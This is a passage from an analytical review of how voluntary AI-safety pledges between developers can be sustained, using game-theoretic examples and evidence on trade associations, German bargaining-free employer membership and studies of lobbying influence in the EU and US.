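In the original six-firm example, a firm that adopts the pledge alone loses 7, and a firm that abandons it while the other five comply gains 7. Cheaper adoption reduces both figures. If independent testing cost 4 instead of 10, both would fall to 1, and two firms would be enough to sustain the pledge. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, recommends several strategies, including technical collaboration, which might reduce costs through shared testing methods.

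### Promises that depend on what rivals do

In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down can't last because each developer would gain by speeding up again. But developers in the model each choose a research share once and keep to it, so they can't punish a rival that breaks its promise. A conditional commitment, which binds a firm only while its rivals comply, is meant to let firms respond in this way.

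Suppose all six firms in the original example sign a pledge that lapses if any of them leaves. A firm that left would get nothing instead of 15, so it should prefer to stay and gain 8. But the other five would still gain 5 each by carrying on, so they have a reason to ignore the clause, and a firm that expects them to ignore it will leave anyway. A clause that releases the members when fewer than four comply is more credible, because three firms would lose by carrying on, but it can't stop a fifth or sixth firm from leaving.

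Firms that deal with each other repeatedly have more ways to respond when one of them leaves a pledge. If the same costs and benefits recur every year, a firm that leaves a pledge by all six gains an extra 7 in the first year. If the others then stop complying too, it loses 8 in every later year. This response can be credible, because a firm that expects the others to stop has no reason to keep paying 10 for a benefit of 3. But the remaining five could all do better by agreeing to continue without the firm that left. One of Barrett's treaty models allows for repeated dealings but rules out punishments that the parties would later want to renegotiate, and treaties achieve little in that model too.

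Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examine conditional restraint between two AI firms that can change speed at any time. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only once either firm's capabilities exceed what that research can handle. Each firm can match its pace to safety research or develop at full speed.

The outcome depends on how high the risk is:

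- When it is low, a firm gains by racing even if its rival would keep pacing, so pacing can't last.
- At intermediate levels, each firm wants to pace if its rival does and to race if its rival does. Both outcomes can last.
- When it is high, pacing can last but constant racing by both can't, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't.

For example, suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. If the risk is the same however far a firm is ahead of safety research, the intermediate range of disaster rates is 0.5 to 1. Faster safety research lowers both limits and makes cooperation easier.

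In the intermediate range, the two firms can sustain pacing if each paces until either one departs from it, then races forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that a voluntary agreement on speed can hold without government, at least between two firms. But if one of them is a dissenting outsider at the frontier that will race whatever happens, the other does best to race as well, even if it would have preferred to slow down.

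*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that can each stop development permanently but suspect that the other may never stop. When trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. With intermediate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever.

People in a laboratory also respond to what their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their opponents' behaviour and the fear of falling behind helped to explain unsafe choices. Attitudes to risk alone could not explain them. This supports the assumption that restraint is often conditional on what rivals do, though the participants had much less at stake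 than an AI company does.

Whether a pledge survives can depend on how its release clause is worded. In the original six-firm example, a clause that releases everyone if one competitor declines to sign would destroy the coalition of four, even though the members gain from the coalition. If outsiders take business from members, the clause should instead release members when fewer than five firms comply. A developer that puts such a clause in its own safety policy, as some have done, also has to decide which competitors count. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that the developer should consider mainly its closest rival, because a promise that lapses whenever a distant competitor is less careful would give up safety for no good reason.

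### How verification changes the game

A firm can respond to a broken promise only after it finds out. In the yearly version of the six-firm pledge, a firm that leaves gains 7 if the others find out after one year and 21 if they find out after three. It then loses 8 for each later year without the pledge, so one such year outweighs the gain of 7, but it takes three to outweigh the gain of 21.

AI developers can keep a new model secret until they release it. Fudenberg and Koh found that in the intermediate range of risk, pacing can hold only if the delay between developing a model and revealing it is short enough. During the delay, a firm can race without its rival noticing and build a lasting lead. With a constant risk, the values from the earlier example, and future profits discounted at a rate of 3, their equations imply that the longest delay that allows pacing is about seven times as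 long at a disaster rate of 0.9 as at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies, such as the independent organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, because in their model the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The conclusions differ because their teams choose a safety level once and can't make it depend on what the others do, so they can use information to judge how close the race is but not to cooperate. It may therefore be better for evaluators to report whether a developer has kept its promises than to reveal how capable its models are, though an agreement to limit capabilities would require evaluators to report both.

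Faster detection can also backfire when firms can respond to what they detect. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm sometimes prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, and faster detection reduces what it loses by waiting. When trust is intermediate, speeding up detection can therefore remove the outcome in which both firms stop early, and restore it only when detection becomes faster still.

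Verification also costs money. *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries* (McEvoy and Stranlund, 2007) points out that even voluntary agreements must be enforced, and studies how the cost affects participation. Suppose verification adds 3 to each member's cost in the original six-firm example. Four members would each pay 13 for a benefit of 12, so the pledge now needs five members. This makes the pledge harder to start, but it covers one more firm if it does. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) notes that violations of deals between AI developers are easier to notice when there are only a few developers, but the developers still have to pay to verify each deal.

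Even prompt detection may not be enough if the first firm to break an agreement gains a lasting advantage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models an agreement between two states and finds that it is more stable when defecting first adds less to a state's chance of winning the race. The agreement is also more stable when it greatly reduces the probability of catastrophe, because both states then lose more if it collapses.

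The White House accord calls for external auditors, but Gan notes that it doesn't require the companies to publish the results. Unless the companies share the results privately, a signatory can't use the audits to check that its rivals are complying, so it can't make its own restraint depend on the findings.

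## Data on which firms join and which lobby alone

It is easier to observe who pays for an industry's lobbying than who keeps a safety pledge. A 1995 US law requires lobbyists to report how much each client pays them and which issues they work on, so researchers can compare what firms spend on their own lobbying with what their associations spend.

### Lobbying together or alone

Bombardini and Trebbi used these reports to test their prediction that firms with similar products are more likely to lobby together. For lobbying on trade policy from 1999 to 2001, they matched each client to an industry by hand and calculated what share of each industry's spending came from individual firms.

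In 40 to 55 per cent of industries, depending on which industries had complete data, firms acting alone did more than 90 per cent of the lobbying. In another 15 to 20 per cent, associations did more than 90 per cent.

Bombardini and Trebbi sorted industries into three groups by how readily customers switch between their products. The share of lobbying done by firms on their own was 18 to 28 percentage points higher in the group where customers switch least readily than in the other two. It was also higher in industries where the four largest firms produced more of the output.

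The difference of 18 to 28 points is in an underlying tendency, which the statistical method allows to fall below 0 or rise above 100 per cent. Many industries are already near those limits, so the difference in actual shares would be smaller. The result is also a correlation, so something else about industries with similar products, such as a long habit of cooperation, could explain part of it.

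Drope and Hansen (2009), in *New Evidence for the Theory of Groups*, seem to have found the opposite. Using data on lobbying by associations in 1999 and 2000, they found that concentrated industries were more likely than competitive ones to have a politically active association. They took this as support for Olson's argument that free riding is easier to overcome when a few firms have most of the industry's business.

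The two results are compatible, because Drope and Hansen measured whether an association is active at all, while Bombardini and Trebbi measured how much of the spending goes through it. Suppose there are ten concentrated industries and ten competitive ones, with these invented figures:

| | Concentrated industries | Competitive industries |
|---|---|---|
| Industries with an active association | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
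| Association's share of spending where it is active | 25% | 90% |
| Industries where only single firms lobby | 2 | 0 |
| Industries where nobody lobbies | 0 | 6 |
| Association's average share where anybody lobbies | 20% | 90% |

Concentrated industries are twice as likely to have an active association, in line with Drope and Hansen's result. But their associations account for a much smaller share of lobbying spending, because the large firms also lobby alone and spend more. This is in line with Bombardini and Trebbi's result.

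This result doesn't depend on the six silent industries, which may have lobbied at other times, since more than 84 per cent of US industries lobbied on trade at some point between 1998 and 2008. If individual firms lobbied in all six, the associations' average share in competitive industries would fall to 36 per cent, still higher than 20 per cent. The two teams disagree about how much free riding matters in competitive industries. To settle this, researchers would need both measures for the same industries and issues, since Bombardini and Trebbi looked only at trade.

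Egerod and colleagues provide some indirect support for Drope and Hansen. They found that associations in more concentrated industries have larger budgets, and that those with larger budgets spend more on lobbying. The first relationship is weak, however. Their estimate implies that if one industry is twice as concentrated as another on a standard index, its association's budget is only about 8 per cent larger.

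They also found that only 733 of the 1,695 associations whose tax filings they could match registered to lobby the federal government at any time from 1998 to 2019. Among all those with budget data, the average association spent about 1 per cent of its budget on federal lobbying. A firm that belongs to an association may therefore be paying for something other than federal lobbying.

Frontier AI has few developers, which is associated with lobbying alone in Bombardini and Trebbi's data. But customers can switch between AI models fairly easily, which is associated with lobbying together. Drope and Hansen's result suggests that the industry will have an active association, though its largest members may still spend more on their own lobbyists.

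### Which firms belong

US companies don't report their association memberships to any central register, so Hoberg and Neretina (2024), in *Do Trade Associations Matter to Corporate Strategies?*, searched archived copies of associations' websites for the names of listed companies, year by year from 1999 to 2022. They estimate that 48.5 per cent of listed firms belong to at least one industry-specific association.

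That figure comes from the October 2024 version of Hoberg and Neretina's paper. Their draft from that March put it at 45.6 per cent. The method could overcount members, since a website may name a company that only sponsored a conference, or undercount them, since some associations keep their membership lists private. The estimate also leaves out unlisted companies and general bodies such as the US Chamber of Commerce.

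Firms that belonged to industry associations were typically older, larger and more profitable than those that didn't, and their spending on research and development had fallen. Hoberg and Neretina concluded that firms tend to join when they have fewer opportunities to innovate. AI developers don't fit this profile, since most are young or investing heavily in research. But the profile comes from a simple comparison of members and non-members, and a young firm may have other reasons to join, such as a new law that threatens its whole industry.

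It is harder to tell what membership does for a firm. Profitable firms may be more likely to join, in which case members would earn more even if the association did nothing for them. Hoberg and Neretina therefore looked for influences on membership that had nothing to do with the firm's own industry. They used two:

- **Directors' connections.** They measured how many associations a firm's contacts in other industries had joined. The contacts were companies linked to it by directors who shared a board, a former employer, a university or a social club.
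- **Neighbours.** They made the same calculation for companies in other industries that were within 100 miles and had between a tenth and ten times the firm's market value.

For example, suppose a director of a paint company also sits on the board of a hospital chain that belongs to several associations. The director may recommend that the paint company join one too. The hospital chain's memberships shouldn't directly affect paint sales, so if the paint company's profits rise after it joins, its membership is a plausible cause.

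With both methods, Hoberg and Neretina found that joining an association raised firms' profits and the margin between their prices and costs. Members also became more efficient, had steadier earnings, and invested more, including in research. Firms' research spending thus tends to fall before they join and rise as a result of joining.

These gains suggest that associations offer valuable selective benefits, since firms outside didn't share them equally. But members could also earn higher margins by colluding, for instance by agreeing to stay out of each other's markets. To test this, Hoberg and Neretina looked at how pairs of competitors expanded across US states. If associations mainly spread useful information, two members should hear about the same promising states and both enter them, whereas members who were dividing up the country might enter different states, such as New York and Florida.

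When two competitors were both heavily involved in associations, they were more likely to expand into different states from each other. This pattern was strongest among large firms, those with few rivals and those in concentrated markets. For small firms and competitive markets, the evidence favoured efficiency as the explanation. Shop scanner data gave some inconclusive evidence of higher prices.

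Hoberg and Neretina think it more likely that competitors make informal arrangements on the sidelines of meetings than that associations organise collusion. Their March draft found a similar pattern in expansion abroad, but also found that competitors in associations tended to adopt the same technologies at the same time, which looks more like shared learning.

The weak point in these methods is the assumption that a firm's contacts and neighbours affect it only through its memberships. The paint company's director might also pick up cost-cutting ideas at the hospital chain, and those could raise profits without any association. Cabezon, Hoberg and Neretina (2026), who used the same membership data in *Trade Associations and Shared Industry Governance*, acknowledged that these methods can't fully settle cause and effect.

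Cabezon and colleagues studied executives' pay and found that companies paid their executives more after fellow association members had done well, and less after competitors outside the association had done well, even when the company's own results were the same. This would encourage executives to cooperate with other members on research or standards, but equally to avoid competing with them. Cabezon and colleagues leave that second possibility to a separate study.

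### Who pays, votes and sits on the board

Egerod and colleagues used dues, voting rules and board seats to study which members decide what an association does, which a list of members doesn't show.

Of the 1,013 associations with information on dues, 87 per cent charged some members more than others. In a typical association, the highest rate was about four times the lowest but only a third higher than the second-highest. Associations with larger budgets had wider gaps between the top and bottom rates. These ratios don't account for how many firms pay each rate, so they can't show exactly how much of an association's income comes from its largest members.

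Voting is much more equal. Egerod and colleagues asked the US tax authority for the founding documents of 328 randomly chosen associations and received 112 sets:

| Voting rule | Share of associations |
|---|---|
| One vote for each member | 46% |
| Equal votes for full members, none for other classes | 22% |
| Every member sits on the board and has one vote | 9% |
| Votes in proportion to money or other resources | 10% |
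| No vote for members who are not on the board | 6% |

The US Chamber of Commerce's model rules for local chambers offer a choice between the first and fourth kinds of voting rule. Under the fourth, a member gets more votes the more it invests, up to a limit of ten. An association that wants to claim to speak for a whole industry has a reason to prefer equal votes, because small firms may not join if they expect to lose every vote. The sample can't show how common each rule is nationally, because the missing documents were probably not missing at random. An association's age seems to have affected whether the authority still had its documents.

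Even with equal votes, association boards have not resembled the membership. Egerod and colleagues used tax filings from 2010 to 2020 to match the names of board members to the listed companies they worked for. Companies with a seat on an association's board had more than eight times the assets of other listed companies in the same industry.

Listed companies with a board seat were also far more likely to lobby on their own. In a given year, about 38 per cent of them lobbied the federal government, compared with about 8 per cent of those without a seat. Within the same industry, the gap was still 25 percentage points. Companies therefore often lobby on their own as well as through an association, even though an industry may spend mostly on one or the other.

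Egerod and colleagues also tested whether these companies change what the association does. For each association that gained a board member from a company with a record of lobbying, they estimated how likely the association would have been to lobby without that member. They based the estimate on the association's own past and on the trend among associations that had no such member at the time.

Associations became more likely to lobby after a large company of this kind arrived, if their boards changed slowly. The arrival made no clear difference where boards changed quickly. Unequal dues didn't strengthen the effect in the main analysis, but they did when Egerod and colleagues matched associations to lobbying records differently.

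This result may not be causal. A company that lobbies may seek a board seat because it expects the association to start lobbying soon. The measure of board turnover is also rough. Egerod and colleagues classed a board as slow to change if at least one listed company reappeared on it over four years, but in the median association they could link only 4 per cent of the people to a listed company. Some boards may therefore appear to change quickly only because the data omit the companies that stayed.

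Most associations replace more than half of their board within four years, while their chief executives often stay longer. A company that wants lasting influence may therefore have to keep winning seats or build a good relationship with the staff. The study covers companies that join a board, so it can't show whether an association lobbies less after a large company leaves.

### Members that refuse the main obligation

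The best data on partial membership come from German employers' associations. They mainly negotiate wages and working hours with trade unions, and ordinary members must follow the resulting agreement. In the 1990s, some associations began to offer "bargaining-free" membership, which removes that obligation. *Membership in Employers' Associations and Collective Bargaining Coverage in Germany* (Jirjahn, 2021) explains that bargaining-free members can use the association's legal advice, lobbying and personnel services, but don't qualify for its payments to firms during a strike. The associations reserve this selective benefit for full members, as in the earlier example of two AI developers and a shared testing rule.

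*Sachzwang oder Programm?* (Behrens and Helfen, 2016) reports a survey of the directors of German business associations in 2012 and 2013. Of the 114 employers' associations analysed, 61 per cent allowed some form of membership without the wage agreement, and 48 per cent had written it into their statutes as a formal status. Where it existed, an average of 48 per cent of member firms used it. Behrens and Helfen wrote to 1,129 associations of all kinds but could use replies from only 178, so the percentages may not be accurate for the whole country.

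Few associations offered the option in the early 1990s, largely because it was unclear whether courts would accept it. If courts had rejected it, firms that thought they had escaped the wage agreement might still have been bound by it. The option spread quickly after a regional court accepted it in 1995, and most of the associations that wanted it had introduced it before the Federal Labour Court ruled on it in 2005.

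In construction, only 15 per cent of associations had made bargaining-free membership a formal status. The government often extends wage agreements in that industry to every firm, so a firm would gain little from such membership. A government can therefore remove the appeal of bargaining-free membership without changing the associations themselves.

Behrens and Helfen also found that an association was more likely to offer the option if its director was critical of the existing bargaining system, even after they accounted for other differences between associations. In *Small change, big impact?* (2019), they concluded that associations had made a strategic choice and were not simply responding to market pressure.

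*Unions and Employers' Associations in Germany* (Schnabel, 2025) cites a 2007 survey of companies with at least 150 employees, in which bargaining-free membership was more common among smaller, younger and foreign-owned companies. It was also more common where fewer workers belonged to a union or where there was no works council, the elected body that represents a company's employees.

These firms often object to what the association negotiates. Schnabel writes that small car-industry suppliers complain that large carmakers agree to high wages and then press their suppliers to absorb the cost, although the suppliers have to pay the same wages. Such a supplier is closer to a dissenting outsider than to a free rider, but it still wants the association's legal advice. Schnabel notes that small firms tend to say they join for services, while large firms emphasise influence and protection against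 unions.

Gesamtmetall, the federation of employers' associations in the metal and electrical industry, publishes the most complete figures. Schulten and Syrovatka (2026), in *Sackgasse Mitgliedschaft ohne Tarif*, used them to trace what happened after the option spread. Böckler Impuls (2026), a magazine of a foundation with links to trade unions, summarises their results. Gesamtmetall's membership fell from about 9,500 firms in the early 1990s to about 4,200 in 2006. In 2007, it began to include the separate associations that some regions had set up for bargaining-free firms, and its membership has grown since then:

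| Year | Member firms | Bargaining-free share | Firms that must follow the wage agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 6,300 | 36.4% | about 4,000 |
| 2024 | 7,300 | 57.3% | about 3,100 |

The last column follows from the other two. Gesamtmetall gained about 1,000 members over these years, while the number bound by its main agreement fell by about 900. The rise in total membership could therefore be mistaken for a rise in the federation's strength.

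The member firms not bound by the wage agreement are mostly small, and in 2024 they employed only about a quarter of the workers in member firms. But they are the majority of member firms, and Schulten and Syrovatka argue that this matters more for Gesamtmetall's political direction. In its current statement of principles, Gesamtmetall calls its own industry-wide agreement too complex and inflexible, and it opposes almost every proposal to bring more firms under such agreements. At the start of 2026, it got its first president from a company that doesn't follow the wage agreement.

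Its agreement also covers much less of the industry than it used to. In 1990, almost half of the firms had to follow it, and they employed 70.6 per cent of the workers. By the time of the study, these shares had fallen to just over a tenth of firms and 46.7 per cent of workers.

It is unclear how much bargaining-free membership contributed to this decline. Many firms in East Germany stayed out after unification because they thought the agreements were too expensive. Even if all of the roughly 2,300 bargaining-free firms in 2007 had once been full members, they would account for less than half of the 5,300 firms that Gesamtmetall had lost by 2006. The rest had resigned or closed, and some of the firms that chose the new status might otherwise have resigned.

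Behrens and Helfen's survey suggests that many existing members downgraded to bargaining-free membership. If associations had mainly used the option to attract new firms, the bargaining-free share should have grown slowly as those firms joined. But the share was nearly as high in associations that introduced the option between 2000 and 2010 (43 per cent) as in those that had it by 1999 (48 per cent). Behrens and Helfen think some associations introduced it under pressure from members, which switched soon afterwards. This is an inference, because they had no yearly figures for these associations.

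The associations' motives are also disputed. Schnabel considers whether they wanted to keep dissatisfied members, to strengthen their position against unions by threatening that more firms would opt out, or to end industry-wide bargaining altogether. He finds weak support in the survey for the first interpretation and little for the second, and he regards the third as too radical.

The threat to opt out can also work against the association. An association negotiating a wage increase has to consider how many members will switch status rather than pay it. Schnabel reports that conflicts between large and small firms have weakened associations' ability to discipline their members. Most observers he cites agree that the new status has made German wage bargaining more fragmented.

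## Studies of how division affects an industry's influence

Membership and spending data can show how firms organise, but not whether a divided industry gets less from government than a united one. To find that out, researchers need to measure influence, and each of their methods misses part of it.

### How researchers measure influence

One method is to compare what a group wanted with what the government decided. For *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) interviewed officials at the European Commission, which proposes EU laws. The officials placed three things on a scale from 0 to 100: each group's position, the final law, and the outcome if no law had passed. A group's score is how many points closer the final law was to its position than the no-law outcome was.

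For example, tyre and car manufacturers were at 0 because they opposed stricter limits on tyre noise, and environmental groups were at 100 because they wanted the strictest limit. Without a law, policy would have stayed at 0. The final law was at 75, so the environmental groups scored 75 and the manufacturers scored −75.

The manufacturers would score −75 whether officials had ignored them or had weakened the law from 100 to 75 at their request. A group can also succeed by luck, as Dür and colleagues acknowledge, because the EU institutions might have agreed on the same law without any lobbying. A group that wants policy to stay where it would be without the law can't score above 0. More than a third of the business groups were in this position, though leaving such groups out didn't change the main results.

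This method also relies on officials' memories. Dür and colleagues compared 251 of the positions officials reported with documents the groups had submitted, and the two agreed closely. That check didn't cover officials' judgement of where the final law ended up.

A second method is to interview the people involved about who succeeded. Truijens and Hanegraaff interviewed both lobbyists and officials for *The two faces of conflict* (2020). Interviews can reveal influence that is hard to see in a legal text, such as when officials dropped a measure because they expected too much resistance. But lobbyists may exaggerate their success to impress their members, or play it down so they can ask for more. Truijens and Hanegraaff acknowledge that such answers are subjective, and they checked them against other interviews and the changes in each law.

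Researchers can also compare drafts. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, used software to measure how much the text of US regulations changed during a late stage of review. The method doesn't depend on anybody's memory, but the amount of changed text doesn't show who benefited. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, addresses this by having people judge whether each coalition got the outcome it sought in a random sample of rules.

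Most of these studies begin after a government has proposed something, so they leave out any industry that persuaded officials never to propose a rule. Such an industry may have had more influence than any group in the data.

### When business faces opposition

Dür and colleagues studied 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010. They identified 112 disputed issues and 1,043 positions that businesses and other groups took on them. Citizen groups, such as environmental and consumer organisations, did much better than business on average, but the gap was smaller when there was little conflict:

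| | Average score of business | Average score of citizen groups |
|---|---|---|
| All issues | −1.8 | 25.2 |
| Issues with less conflict | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| Issues with more conflict | −8.7 | 28.1 |

After accounting for other differences between groups and issues, they found that business did about as well as citizen groups where conflict was lowest. Their explanation is that the Commission has no money to distribute in most fields, so it can do little except regulate. Many of its proposals therefore impose costs on firms, which would rather have no law, while citizen groups often want the same change as the Commission.

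This study measures conflict as the spread of all the groups' positions on an issue. Conflict can be high both when an industry is united against environmental groups and when its firms disagree with each other, so these averages don't show how a split among firms affects the industry's influence.

The best-known American figures have a similar limitation. *Advocates and Interest Representation in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2010) describes a project that followed 98 randomly chosen policy issues for four years and recorded who got what they wanted. Penn State's *Businesses don't always get what they want* (2015), a summary of later results, reports that businesses succeeded 89 per cent of the time when unopposed, compared with 33 per cent for unopposed citizen groups. When citizen groups and others opposed them, businesses had no advantage.

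Business was unopposed on only nine of the 98 issues studied in *Assessing business advantage in Washington lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015), so the 89 per cent figure appears to mean eight successes out of nine. One more failure would have reduced it to 78 per cent.

Unopposed requests also tend to be easier to grant. Penn State's example is funding for an army helicopter, which few people outside the defence industry would have a reason to oppose. A business that made a more controversial request couldn't expect the same success just because its competitors stayed quiet.

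Haeder and Yackee studied regulations under review by the Office of Management and Budget, the part of the White House that checks major rules before agencies publish them. They expected officials to change a rule more when all the lobbyists were of the same type, because the change would be less likely to anger anybody. They found no clear effect overall, but each additional meeting that only industry groups attended was associated with a 2.3 percentage point increase in the share of the text that changed.

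Part of that association may come from the amount of lobbying, since a rule with ten industry meetings has attracted more attention than a rule with one. Each additional group of any type that lobbied was associated with a further 0.6 points of change. Firms that attend industry-only meetings may also disagree with each other, so the result is better evidence about the effect of having no opponents present than about the effect of unity among firms.

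Studies of unity within a coalition address the question more directly. Truijens and Hanegraaff cite Nelson and Yackee (2012), who found that coalitions have more influence on US rulemaking when their members express the same position. They also cite a study by Rasmussen (2015) of four European lobbying campaigns, which found that the unity of European business federations was one of the most important reasons for business success.

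In the 2009 version of their paper, Bombardini and Trebbi compared many US industries and found that those that did more of their trade lobbying through associations had more protection from imports. Where associations' share of lobbying spending was 40 percentage points higher, tariffs were about 5 per cent higher and other trade barriers, such as quotas, were 32 to 38 per cent higher, depending on the measure used.

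This could mean that associations are more persuasive than individual firms, perhaps because politicians find their information more useful. But whatever leads firms to lobby together might also lead to protection. To address this, Bombardini and Trebbi used an approach like Hoberg and Neretina's, but based on location, since firms near each other should find it easier to organise.

The weakness of this approach is that an industry clustered in one area may matter more to that area's politicians, whether or not it has an association. Some firms that paid for joint lobbying may also have disliked what the association asked for.

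### Why a split among similar groups matters

Truijens and Hanegraaff separate two kinds of conflict that the larger studies tend to combine. External conflict is between groups that officials expect to disagree, such as chemical companies and environmental organisations. Internal conflict is open disagreement among firms, or among citizen groups, that officials expect to be on the same side.

In their explanation, officials don't have time to assess every argument in hundreds of submissions, so they look for simpler signs of how much support a proposal has. When industry opposes a rule and environmental groups support it, officials recognise a familiar dispute. They can choose a side or look for a compromise, but either way they have to take both sides' demands seriously.

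When similar firms contradict each other, an official can't tell what the industry wants or whose information to trust. The official also has less to gain from making a concession, since none will satisfy the whole industry, and may postpone the decision until the industry's position is clearer. An official who already has a strong view may instead act on it, since part of the industry will support any decision or at least not oppose it.

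If officials respond by delaying, firms that want a new law lose, but a dissenting outsider may get what it wants. If officials instead go ahead with their own plan, every firm may lose, including the one that caused the split. Breaking ranks to stop a law is therefore risky, and more so when officials are already determined to act.

Truijens and Hanegraaff chose four EU laws with different combinations of internal and external conflict, and conducted 61 interviews about them, at least 12 for each law.

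| Law | Conflict among similar groups | Conflict between business and citizen groups | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension funds directive | Low | Low | The Commission dropped its central proposal |
| Industrial Emissions Directive | Low | High | Binding standards with limited exceptions |
| Directive on child sexual abuse | High, among citizen groups | Low | Compulsory website blocking became optional |
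| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | High, among both | High | Parliament's lead negotiator kept close to his original plan |

**Pension funds.** In 2011, the Commission began trying to tighten its rules on pension funds. It wanted to set minimum capital levels and give a European regulator more power over the funds. Pension funds, employers, trade unions, asset managers and private equity firms formed a coalition called the Group of Nine to oppose the plan.

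These organisations would have disagreed about many details, so the head of the pension funds' association deliberately kept their common position broad. Insurers had a different view, but they didn't support the Commission or obstruct the coalition. The Commission still favoured capital requirements but dropped them because opposition was so strong. An official from the European regulator also suggested in an interview that the coalition's arguments hadn't persuaded policymakers.

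This is Truijens and Hanegraaff's clearest example of influence, because the officials were largely united and did something they didn't want to do. It is less clear how much of that influence came from agreement within the pension industry and how much from the surprising alliance of employers, unions and investors.

**Industrial emissions.** The Commission wanted large factories' pollution permits to follow the best available techniques in each industry. Environmental groups wanted these techniques to be binding with few exceptions, while a coalition of energy-intensive industries wanted them to be only guidance, with plenty of room for exceptions. The final law made them binding but allowed exceptions if a factory could justify them on strict economic and technical grounds.

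Truijens and Hanegraaff conclude that both sides had considerable influence because each was united, and report that both supported the result. But the environmental groups largely wanted what the Commission already wanted, and industry lost on the main question and won a narrow exception. The case supports the claim that lobbyists can have influence despite external conflict, but it doesn't show that a united industry can expect to get half of what it wants.

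**Child sexual abuse.** The Commission proposed requiring EU countries to block websites that displayed images of child abuse. It expected almost no opposition. Child-protection groups supported the proposal, but privacy groups argued that blocking was ineffective and threatened people's rights. Others worried that it would leave the underlying crimes unsolved.

The final law allowed countries to block these websites but didn't require them to. Neither side thought it had won, since child-protection groups had lost the requirement and privacy groups had failed to remove blocking from the law. EU institutions later did little to enforce the law, which Truijens and Hanegraaff interpret as a way of putting off the decision. Another interpretation is that the privacy groups achieved a lot by making blocking optional.

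The GDPR set rules for how organisations use personal data. Companies disagreed about so many parts of it that they had no common position, and citizen groups were divided too. Jan Albrecht, who led the negotiations for the European Parliament, said he wanted to make everybody "equally unhappy".

Albrecht's office met hundreds of lobbyists. An assistant told Truijens and Hanegraaff that the office had already set its goals and held the meetings mainly to learn what companies were telling other politicians. The companies therefore had plenty of access but little effect on Albrecht's decisions. The final law kept fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which business groups had strongly opposed.

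According to a former chair of the EU's group of data protection authorities, divided companies also have trouble because officials avoid making deals with individual organisations for fear of looking partial. An association can present a concession as something the industry needs, but a company that lobbies for its own version appears to be asking for a favour.

Truijens and Hanegraaff conclude that similar groups must agree with each other to have influence, but that they can still have plenty of it when other groups oppose them. They studied only four cases, so they present this as an idea for others to test.

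Another problem with their evidence is that policymakers were divided in the same two cases as the lobbyists. Policymakers largely agreed about pension funds and industrial emissions but disagreed about website blocking and data protection. A divided parliament may produce a vague compromise even if the lobbyists are united. Disagreement among policymakers could even cause disagreement among lobbyists, by giving each lobbyist somebody to support.

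The GDPR is also the only one of the four cases in which businesses disagreed with each other, and it attracted unusual public attention. Truijens and Hanegraaff note that politicians may be less willing to favour business when the public is watching. The cases therefore can't show what would happen if a few large companies disagreed about a law that nobody else cared about.

### When united firms still lose

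Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) challenges the idea that unity makes business powerful. According to Hojnacki and colleagues' summary, Smith argues that the issues that unite businesses tend to be prominent and to attract citizen groups as well, and that public attention limits what business can achieve. On these issues, elected politicians have more reason to worry about voters than about lobbyists.

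For example, nearly every company might oppose a higher tax on profits, but millions of voters have opinions about taxes, so an election may settle the matter. A rule on how to label industrial chemicals might divide the manufacturers, but hardly any voters would hear about it, so the manufacturers with the best lobbyists could get what they want. Some manufacturers would then have much more influence over the rule that divided their industry than businesses had over the tax they united against.

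If Smith is right, comparing united industries with divided ones is misleading unless the issues are equally prominent. That doesn't mean unity is harmful, since a split over the profits tax might make the companies' position even worse.

Dür and colleagues made a comparison of this kind, separating issues on which businesses took similar positions from those on which they were far apart, and accounting for media attention and other factors. Business scored about 29 points lower than citizen groups when it was united and 21 points lower when it was divided. If unity helped business, the gap should have been smaller when it was united. The difference between the two gaps could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that unity helps.

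The scoring method may explain part of this result. Suppose policy would be at 0 without a law, and the final law is at 50. If two companies both want 0, each scores −50. If one wants 0 and the other wants 100, they score −50 and 50, which averages 0. The divided companies have a better average under the same law because it moved policy toward what one of them wanted. Dür and colleagues accounted for how far each group was from the Commission's position, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

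Their data also raise a question about the mechanism that Truijens and Hanegraaff propose. Business positions were far apart on 55 of the 91 issues in this part of the analysis. If officials see companies disagree on most issues, another disagreement shouldn't surprise or confuse them.

But the two studies may be measuring different things. Companies can have different preferences without contradicting each other in public, and Dür and colleagues recorded only the preferences. An official might expect a small supplier and a large manufacturer to want different rules, but be surprised when two leading manufacturers publicly disagree about whether a rule is needed at all. If so, the damage to the industry's influence depends on which firms disagree, how openly, and how far apart they are.

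### Support from outside the industry

A divided industry may be able to compensate with support from other industries. *Capital United?* (Pagliari and Young, 2015) examined how often this happens, using 19,597 letters responding to 630 proposals for regulating finance, energy, agriculture, telecommunications and pharmaceuticals. The proposals came from the EU and five countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom.

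They counted the letters from businesses outside the regulated industry. For a sample of the proposals, they also checked whether these businesses wanted stricter or more lenient rules, and whether the regulated industry agreed. They treated support as strong when many outside businesses wrote and their views matched the industry's.

Most proposals attracted few letters from other industries. Finance received the most support overall, and energy nearly as much. Far fewer businesses wrote about drug regulation than about financial regulation, but those that did agreed with the pharmaceutical industry about as often as those writing about financial regulation agreed with finance.

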